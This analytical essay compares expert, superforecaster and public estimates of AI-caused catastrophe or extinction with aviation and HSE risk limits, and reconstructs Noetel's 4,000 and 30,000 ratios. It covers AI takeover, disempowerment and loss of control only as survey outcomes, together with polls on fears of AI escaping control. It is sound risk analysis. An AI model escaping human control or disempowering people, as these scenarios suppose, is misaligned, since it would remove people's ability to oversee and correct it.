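*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 5%. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing extinction, but that the chance would need to be around 30% before prevention became the very highest priority. Of the survey results, this 30% figure is the most likely to be mistaken for a public limit on acceptable risk.

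This result doesn't show that the public would accept a 30% chance of extinction, which is 30 times the risk that half of SARA's respondents refused, because participants were ranking extinction against society's other problems, such as poverty and disease. A risk can be far too high without being the most urgent problem. For example, a couple may decide that a 1 in 500 chance of a house fire each year is unacceptable, and buy smoke alarms and rewire the kitchen, but still pay for rent and food first. They would probably put fire first only if they smelled smoke.

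Ruth would accept up to a 0.01% chance of extinction caused by AI, but she expects a 10% chance. She could also think that governments should put preventing extinction ahead of everything else, including hospitals and schools, only if the chance reached 30%. Between 0.01% and 30%, where she thinks we are now, she would want governments to do much more about the risk alongside their other work, which is roughly what Coleman and colleagues' participants wanted.

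Their answers are weak evidence that most people's limit is below 5%, since they thought extinction was about that likely and wanted society to do much more to prevent it. People can want to reduce a risk that they are willing to live with, and HSE requires operators to reduce tolerable risks. The 5% also covers asteroids and nuclear war, from which nobody expects a benefit, whereas some people might accept a higher risk from AI in return for its potential benefits.

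British polls also show a difference between caring about a problem and putting it first. In Dupont's polls, 48% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 12% disagreed. But when respondents chose three issues on which politicians should do more, only 4% picked regulating new technologies such as AI, while 50% picked National Health Service waiting lists.

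A threshold of 30% is still surprisingly high for anyone who ranks problems by expected deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, or about 44 million by 2100 if nothing changes. A 0.6% chance of extinction by then means 48 million expected deaths, so by this measure extinction would overtake malaria at a probability 50 times lower than participants' threshold. Participants may have doubted that money could do much to prevent extinction, or felt that people who are certainly dying now have a stronger claim than people who might die later. Either would be a reason to spend the next pound on malaria without implying that a 29% chance of everyone dying is acceptable.

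## What chance of catastrophe do experts and the public expect?

Whether AI already exceeds the risk people would accept depends on how large the risk is. Researchers can't measure it by counting past cases, as engineers can with plane crashes, because AI has never caused such a catastrophe. They have instead collected estimates from forecasters, AI scientists and the public. Individual answers range from about one in a million to 80%, partly because people disagree and partly because researchers asked about different events over different periods.

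### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers recruited 89 superforecasters (people who had proven accurate in forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers. The participants first made forecasts alone, then spent months trying to persuade one another.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. The superforecasters' 2.13% rounds to the 2% that Noetel cites as his lowest expert estimate.

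The months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Individuals differed far more than the groups did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile estimate of the chance of extinction was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

It is hard to know which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record on questions about 2100. The experts knew more about AI, but they were probably worried about its dangers before they chose to specialise in them. Both sets of forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the month after the tournament ended.

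### What AI researchers answered

The longest series of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led its survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 answered.

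Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

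A minority of very high answers pulls the means well above the medians, so "the typical researcher says 16%" is wrong.

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group with the narrower question gave the larger number. This is probably because a specific story makes a disaster easier to imagine. If so, the answers are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

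In response to a separate question, 68.3% of these researchers thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would be more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 invited researchers replied and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them. On the first version of the question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

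The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the change. People asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers such as these, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few answers change. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. In the latest round the share across all three versions was 51%, so a modest shift was enough to raise the median to 10%.

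Campaigners sometimes leave out part of the survey question. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in disaster, told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) prints this without noting that the question also covers permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts' figures do not show how the 10% divides between extinction and disempowerment, so the median chance of everyone dying could be well below 10%.

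The latest round also shows that AI researchers' forecasts of catastrophe do not simply determine how fast they want AI to progress. When asked what pace of progress over five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose slower, 29% the current pace and 34% faster. If the people who answered that question resemble those who gave probabilities, at least one researcher in six sees a 10% or greater chance of extinction or disempowerment and would still not choose a slower pace. Some of them may accept that risk for the benefits, and others may think a slower pace would not reduce it.

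### Slow and rapid progress

The organisers of the 2022 tournament now run a standing survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, they asked again about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This time they asked for separate forecasts for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI:

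| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way helps because much of the disagreement about AI risk is disagreement about how capable AI will become. Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They differed on whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

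To estimate the overall risk, we need to know how likely each scenario is. The forum post *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier wave, the average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians and combines two waves of the survey. A commenter under the post also argues that the organisers misreported the answers about the scenarios.

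Extinction is less likely than a catastrophe of this kind, because any sudden extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity. In 2022 the AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as catastrophe. At the same ratio, LEAP's 2% and 10% chances of catastrophe would correspond to 0.5% and 2.5% chances of extinction.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median of 10% is therefore the middle of a wide range.

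### A million deaths or $100 billion

MIT's study of 272 experts found much higher figures, using the broad definition of catastrophe described in the opening section. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full account. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others thought. They ran three rounds in late 2025, covering 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to weapons.

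The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, they put it above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. According to MIT, the chance stayed above 5% for all 24 risks even with those safeguards.

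These figures are a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because most of the 24 risks, such as fraud or overreliance on chatbots, could reach the catastrophic level through financial loss without killing anyone. The 18 probabilities also cannot be added together. If they were independent and each 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But the risks overlap heavily. A single cyberattack could count under weapons, security and dangerous capabilities, so the overall chance these experts had in mind must be lower.

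LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave about the same chance for a typical single risk, even though LEAP's estimate covers any such event and its threshold is far lower for deaths and the same for money. Part of the Delphi experts' greater pessimism must come from the intangible harms their study counted, such as lost privacy. The Delphi panel's makeup probably explains some of the rest, because many of its members work on AI risk and governance.

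### Why the numbers cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to average all these estimates into one expert forecast. The table shows why the result would mean nothing.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity killed by AI within five years | By 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | Median 12% |
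| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over a tenth of humanity killed by AI within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
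| Delphi experts, late 2025 (MIT) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable intangible harm | 2025 to 2030 | Mean over 10% for each of 18 risks |

Three of the rows give a figure of 10%, but each refers to something different, so averaging them would be meaningless.

Some comparisons work because one outcome includes another. For example, LEAP's catastrophe includes any sudden extinction. But without contradiction, someone could give LEAP's catastrophe a 10% chance and the outcome in AI Impacts' question a 30% chance, because a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count only in AI Impacts' question.

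Newer surveys define catastrophe in other ways. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or higher. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, while others thought it was low. A third group thought too little is known to make any estimate. Averaging the estimates leaves out this last group, whose answer may be the most defensible.

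Estimates from individuals are even harder to combine. In interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called absurdly high. The interviewers found participants through their own contacts and concede that the sample is not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

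### Objections to the surveys of researchers

Journalists quote the AI Impacts surveys most often, and these surveys have also drawn the most criticism. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in 2023 and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took the danger for granted and most respondents would not analyze the risk carefully.

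Grace replies that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers see extinction as a real concern. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she writes that many people had assumed nobody working in AI was worried, which the answers disprove. Governments must act on some guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She concedes that the figures are rough estimates.

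This is a good reason to ask the question, but it does not make the number accurate. Van Erven's objection is also weaker than it sounds, because a forecast need not come with a mechanism. I can be confident that a chess grandmaster will beat me without knowing which moves she will play. But the objection does show that a respondent with no particular route to catastrophe in mind has little reason to choose 5% over 0.5%. LEAP partly addresses Dietterich's point by collecting written reasons along with the forecasts, and the Delphi study does so by dividing the danger into named risks.

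Separate evidence suggests that the researchers' forecasts are unreliable. In the 2024 round, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could do every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 56-year gap is a reason not to treat the researchers' forecasts of extinction as precise to within a few percentage points.

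The other main objection concerns who responds to the surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she rarely answers emails from strangers. She suspects that respondents are more junior or keen to have their voices heard. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the results because many of the 85% who did not reply may be unconcerned about AI.

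Grace gives several reasons to think the 5% median does not depend on people with a special interest in the danger. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not know that the survey would mention extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left in protest. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later journal version of the 2023 study, found that most groups responded at similar rates.

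The opposite bias is still possible, since some people refused because they think the subject is silly. Grace knows of a few, and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting they could be about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If a tenth of the non-respondents refused because they dismiss the risk, they make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If all other non-respondents resemble the respondents, about 53% of everyone invited would still give at least 5%, and the median would stay at 5%. It would fall below 5% if more than about one in six non-respondents refused for this reason.

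*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that took no such precautions against self-selection. It put a version of AI Impacts' question to the audience of a talk at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend a talk on existential risk are likely to be worried about it, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The Harvard survey also made the question conditional on AI development going "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank box, and took place more than two years later. Its figures describe only that audience and are no guide to what students or the public believe.

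### How the public rates the danger

Pollsters rarely ask the public for a percentage. They usually offer a choice of phrases, as YouGov and Rethink Priorities did in some of their 2023 polls. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. In a Politico poll of September 2026, 17% of Americans said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant chance and 26% a moderate one.

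Other questions produce much smaller numbers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters for the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This is about half the Yahoo figure and close to the quarter of Australians who told Roy Morgan that AI presents a risk of extinction within two decades. The Yahoo figure may be higher because some people took "destroy humanity" to mean ruining society, and because YouGov's "somewhat likely" option gave undecided people an easy answer.

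Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% of the whole sample thought extinction likely without ranking AI there. Jain concludes that these voters do not seem too concerned, which may be right for some of them. But, as in Dupont's British polls, people can care about a danger without putting it first. Someone who thinks extinction is likely only in the distant future, or that no politician can prevent it, has little reason to vote on it. The low ranking may also mean that the belief is shallow, and that people who tick "likely" would not bet on it.

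Several recent polls ask about something short of extinction. CBS News found in September 2026 that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though worrying about this doesn't mean expecting it. Half of the adults surveyed by the Future of Life Institute thought advanced AI would very likely cause significant harm to humanity, but only if companies developed it without proper safeguards. In Russia, the polling company Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in November 2026 whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) puts the share who said yes at over 60%, though its own figures, 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather", add up to 59%. Among respondents over 60, 68% called the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under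 30. In Roy Morgan's Australian poll, by contrast, people aged 25 to 34 were more worried than average.

### Why "likely" is not a percentage

LEAP suggests that the public does not expect a far worse future than experts do, even if "somewhat likely" is read as a little over 50%. When its organisers asked members of the public for a number, the median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 35%. Experts said 62% and superforecasters 70%. This was the only question on which all three groups gave percentages for the same event.

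These answers do not fit the Yahoo poll if "likely" means better than even odds. An AI that destroyed humanity would kill more than 50 people, so if most Americans gave that more than a 50% chance by 2050, most would also have to give LEAP's much smaller event more than 50%. Some Yahoo respondents may have been thinking of a time after 2050, and people who agree to fill in forecasting questionnaires may differ from the general public. But the simplest explanation is that many who chose "somewhat likely" meant about 10% or 20%, which is a frighteningly high chance of everyone dying.

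Experts use words just as loosely. In the Cybernews survey, 30.4% of the AI researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Together they make up about 64%, but only a little over 40% put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 10% or more. The questions differ, since the first assumes a self-improving system, and a major risk may not lead to catastrophe. Even so, about a fifth of these researchers seem to have called the danger plausible while putting the chance of catastrophe below 10%.

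People also attach different odds to the same words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, asked the colleagues who had drafted that sentence together what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Pollsters could avoid the problem by printing a range of probabilities next to each word. Grace and colleagues did so in some of their questions to researchers, where "unlikely" stood for 10% to 40% and "even chance" for 40% to 60%. For extinction, the ranges would need to be much finer than the 1% steps of the slider described in the previous section. Without such ranges, the easiest answer to interpret is that of the 17% of Americans who told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, since "almost certainly" is unlikely to mean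 a small probability. The 26% who saw a moderate chance could have had very different probabilities in mind.

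## How far apart are the public's limit and the experts' estimates?

Noetel writes that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times above the aviation standard that 94% of Australians want, and that AI experts' own assessments put it 30,000 times above. Neither Noetel nor the University of Queensland's announcement shows how he got these ratios from the forecasts. The calculation below is a reconstruction, but it gives almost exactly the published ratios, so Noetel's team probably did something very similar.

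### Deriving the two ratios

The comparison uses about 150 aviation deaths a year worldwide. To get a comparable figure for AI, we add up the expected deaths from each outcome and divide by the number of years.

The probabilities are the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, and the AI experts' were 12% and 3%. Hadshar confirms these figures in an account written with the organisers. Because the catastrophe figures include extinction, we subtract the extinction figure from the catastrophe figure for each group to get the chance of a disaster with many survivors.

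| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction × 8 billion | 0.38%, or 30.4 million deaths | 3%, or 240 million deaths |
| Chance of a lesser catastrophe × 800 million | 1.75%, or 14 million deaths | 9%, or 72 million deaths |
| Expected deaths, 2027 to 2100 | 44.4 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 600,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 | 4,000 | 28,000 |

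Noetel may have skipped the subtraction, which would give ratios of 4,300 and 30,300. The results round to the published figures with or without that step, but the results of other obvious methods do not. For the superforecasters, counting only extinction gives a ratio of 2,700, and treating their whole 2.13% as the chance that everyone dies gives 15,000.

Noetel also asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day, one every four hours. This image fits the reconstruction too, since 600,000 deaths a year is about 1,640 a day, or five and a half planes of 300 people, with one crashing every 4.4 hours.

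The ratios are too low in one respect, because the method counts every lesser catastrophe as killing exactly a tenth of humanity, the minimum in the tournament's definition. A disaster that killed half of all people would count as 800 million deaths instead of 4 billion.

### How safe flying is

Noetel's figure of 150 airline deaths a year is below the recent average. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, 244 in 2024 and an average of 198 a year from 2021 to 2025. The Air India 171 crash accounted for 241 of the 2025 deaths. Using the five-year average lowers the superforecasters' ratio from 4,000 to about 3,000, and using the 2025 total lowers it to about 1,500.

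The risk per flight also depends on how you measure it. IATA's "fatality risk" averaged 0.12 per million flights over the five years, or 1 in 8 million, compared with Noetel's 1 in 30 million. IATA counts a flight on a small propeller plane as much as one on a wide-body jet. Noetel's figure is lower because it is a risk per passenger, and more passengers travel on the larger planes. The risk varies even more by where the airline is registered. In 2025, IATA's measure was 2.19 per million flights for airlines registered in Africa and zero for those registered in Europe.

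These caveats could change the ratio by a factor of two or three, which would still leave the estimated risk from AI far above the limit, but they mean that the first digit of "4,000" is not meaningful. A limit tied to aviation would also change over time. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so the limit would have become more than a third stricter between those periods.

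### The risk to one person

Dividing the superforecasters' 600,000 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people gives each person a 1 in 13,300 chance of dying this way in a given year. That is just under the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year that the British regulator HSE sets for risks imposed on the public. The AI experts' figures give a chance of 1 in 1,900, which is about five times that limit but within the 1 in 1,000 that HSE tolerates for workers.

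Flying is so safe that a risk 4,000 times as high can still pass HSE's test. If everyone on Earth faced a risk at HSE's limit for the public, it would kill 800,000 people a year, more than 5,000 times as many as die in airliners.

HSE might still find the superforecasters' estimate of the risk too high, because it has a separate test for large accidents. A 2.13% chance by 2100 is about 1 in 3,400 a year, which is more than the 1 in 5,000 that HSE allows for an accident killing 50 people. The AI catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many.

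A 5% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.07% a year, is seven times HSE's limit for the public.

Noetel's comparison also depends on how much flying we compare with a year of AI. He divides the deaths from about 4.5 billion passenger journeys among 8 billion people, so he compares a year of living with AI to roughly half a flight. Many Australians fly more than that, and a respondent asked whether AI should be as safe as flying might think of her own trips. The table compares the risk from those trips with the superforecasters' 1 in 13,300.

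| Flights a year | Annual risk at 1 in 30 million per flight | AI risk as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 30 million | 2,250 |
| 10 | 1 in 3 million | 225 |
| 365 | 1 in 82,000 | 6 |

Even someone who took a flight every day of the year would face a sixth of the risk that the superforecasters attribute to AI. This comparison is more robust than the 4,000 figure because it leaves little room to argue about how much flying is a fair comparison.

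### What engineers and physicists have accepted

An extinction risk of 1 in 53 million a year would cause 150 expected deaths a year, the same number as airliners do. Over 74 years, that risk adds up to about 1 in 720,000. Physicists have argued over even stricter limits.

Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists argued from astronomical evidence that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life, and presented this as safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that with 6 billion people alive, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. At 12 a year, the collider would easily have met the aviation standard. Kent still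 thought the bound inadequate. He calculated that to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, the chance would have to be no more than about 1 in 10^15 a year, even on assumptions that are very tolerant of risk and place no value on future generations.

Another group first described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew this description after Kent criticised it. Ruth's limit for extinction by 2100 is also 1 in 10,000. For 8 billion people, that means 800,000 expected deaths, or 10,800 a year until 2100, 72 times as many as airliners cause. If Ruth also told a pollster that AI should be as safe as flying, her limit would be 72 times too loose to meet that standard.

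The earliest limit on the risk of global catastrophe in Kent's account comes from the Second World War. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been greater than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, thought that Compton had made the number up and that the real risk was far smaller. Even so, it is roughly the risk that one decision-maker thought he could defend in a war against Nazi Germany. Kent remarked that comparing it with current opinion would be interesting, and it would have made a good option in SARA. The lowest probability in the questions Noetel reports is 0.5%, more than 1,600 times higher.

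Designers of aircraft and bridges work to looser targets. American aviation regulators expect each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner to have at most about a 1 in a billion chance of happening per flight hour. Under American standards, engineers design highway bridges to have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over a 75-year life. The next table applies each target to the 74 years to 2100 and compares it with the forecasts of extinction. For the aircraft target, it counts every hour of that period as a flight hour.

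| Target | Chance over 74 years | Superforecasters' 0.38%, as a multiple | AI experts' 3%, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent's figure, from radiation policy | 1 in 14 trillion | 51 billion | 400 billion |
| Same expected deaths as airliners | 1 in 720,000 | 2,700 | 22,000 |
| Compton's limit (for one decision) | 1 in 333,000 | 1,300 | 10,000 |
| Highway bridge | 1 in 4,300 | 16 | 130 |
| One kind of fatal aircraft failure | 1 in 1,500 | 6 | 46 |
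| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 136 | 0.5 | 4 |

The last three targets are loose because the accidents they cover are small. Engineers accept a 1 in 4,300 chance of losing a bridge because a collapse kills perhaps a few dozen people and everyone else survives. Nobody designed that number for an event that kills everyone, so an AI that met it would still be much more dangerous than a bridge. The targets in the first three rows allow for the scale of the harm, and the forecasts exceed them by factors ranging from a thousand to hundreds of billions.

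### When the danger arrives

Noetel says that Australians "currently" face the level of risk in his comparison. But the tournament's superforecasters, at least, put nearly all of the danger after 2030. They gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a one in a million chance of causing extinction by then. Counting only the deaths expected this decade gives a very different ratio.

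| Period | Superforecasters: deaths a year | Multiple of aviation | AI experts: deaths a year | Multiple of aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 11,000 | 73 | 530,000 | 3,500 |
| 2031–2050 | 400,000 | 2,600 | 5.7 million | 38,000 |
| 2051–2100 | 730,000 | 4,900 | 3.9 million | 26,000 |

These figures are approximate, because the difference between two medians is not exactly the median for the years between them. They are also old, though in 2022 the tournament's experts gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, which is between the slow-progress and rapid-progress forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel.

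Someone defending Noetel could answer that the later deaths are the relevant ones. A 20-year-old smoker has almost no chance of dying of lung cancer this year, but we still think smoking is dangerous because smoking now leads to deaths later. If today's AI development makes a disaster in 2060 more likely, the people choosing how to develop it should count those later deaths too. That is a good argument that we are on a dangerous path, but it does not support the image of five airliners crashing today.

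### Which forecasters, and which average

Only 30 AI experts answered the tournament's question about catastrophe, and 29 answered the one about extinction, so the ratio of 30,000 depends on estimates from about 30 people.

The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say, a method they call reciprocal scoring. The best scorers were less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people), the medians were 0.088% for extinction and 1.82% for catastrophe, which gives a ratio of 1,900. Among the top fifth of AI experts (five people), the medians were 0.24% and 3%, which gives a ratio of 3,700. Hadshar warns against reading much into this. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting each other, which may only show that they are a small community whose members have talked together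 for years.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrived by 2070. For someone confident that such AI will arrive by then, the higher figure applies, which gives a ratio of more than 7,000 from extinction alone. The Forecasting Research Institute also scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and had both underestimated progress in AI. Their similar near-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer a ratio of 4,000 over one of 30,000, and their underestimates give a modest reason to think that both groups would give higher numbers today.

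The choice between mean and median also matters. To calculate expected deaths while weighting each forecaster equally, we should use the mean, because it takes account of how high the high answers are. The tournament's 5th-percentile estimate of extinction risk, about one in a million, implies 108 expected deaths a year, fewer than airliners cause, while its 95th-percentile estimate, 37%, implies 40 million. Noetel's ratios appear to come from medians. Using the mean instead of the median would more than triple any ratio calculated from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers.

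A higher probability does not always mean a larger ratio, because the definition of the disaster can also change. MIT's experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years for most of the risks they considered, nearly five times the superforecasters' 2.13% for the rest of the century. But the experts counted as few as a million deaths as a catastrophe, and some of their catastrophes would kill nobody. A 10% chance of a million deaths in five years is an expected 20,000 deaths a year, or 130 times aviation's toll.

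### What expected deaths leave out

A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 80 million. Many people would not consider the two equally bad, because humanity would recover from losing 80 million people but not from extinction.

Extinction would also prevent all future births. About 130 million babies are born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at that rate, extinction would prevent 130 billion births, 16 times the number of people alive now. Counting each as a death would raise the superforecasters' ratio from 4,000 to nearly 50,000, and assuming a longer future would raise it without limit. Philosophers disagree about whether never being born is a loss to anyone. Someone who thinks it isn't can keep the lower figure, but should then accept that extinction is bad only because it would kill 8 billion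 people.

The calculation counts every death AI might cause but none it might prevent. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, the same as the superforecasters' expected deaths from AI. If AI wiped out malaria and did nothing else good, the deaths prevented would offset the deaths expected. On the AI experts' figures, AI would have to prevent seven times as many deaths. Leaving out these benefits is a real objection to using aviation as a limit, but the objection assumes we must choose between dangerous AI and none. If a slower, safer approach would also wipe out malaria, only the lives lost by waiting are a reason to go faster.

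The ratio also looks much more exact than it is, because it combines a measured accident rate with the superforecasters' opinion. IATA counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, but there is no comparable count of AI catastrophes. If the superforecasters are wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the true ratio is anywhere from 400 to 40,000.

Even if AI were safe, developers could not yet show that it meets aviation's standard. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees that particular unacceptable events will not happen. Engineers can offer such guarantees for an aircraft because they designed its parts and know what each one does. Developers train advanced AI models instead of assembling them from parts they understand, and cannot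 yet give comparable assurances. Someone who wants AI to be "as safe as flying" may want these guarantees as much as a low death rate, in which case lower forecasts from superforecasters would not be enough.

### If the limit is 1%

The comparison so far has taken the 94%'s answer literally and used aviation's level of risk as the public's limit. SARA's trade question, in which half of respondents refused a 1% chance of catastrophe, suggests a much higher limit. If that limit is 1%, the gap between it and the experts' estimates nearly closes.

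| Forecast | If the 1% is a chance of a tenth of humanity dying | If the 1% is a chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2 times too high | Within the limit |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12 times too high | 3 times too high |

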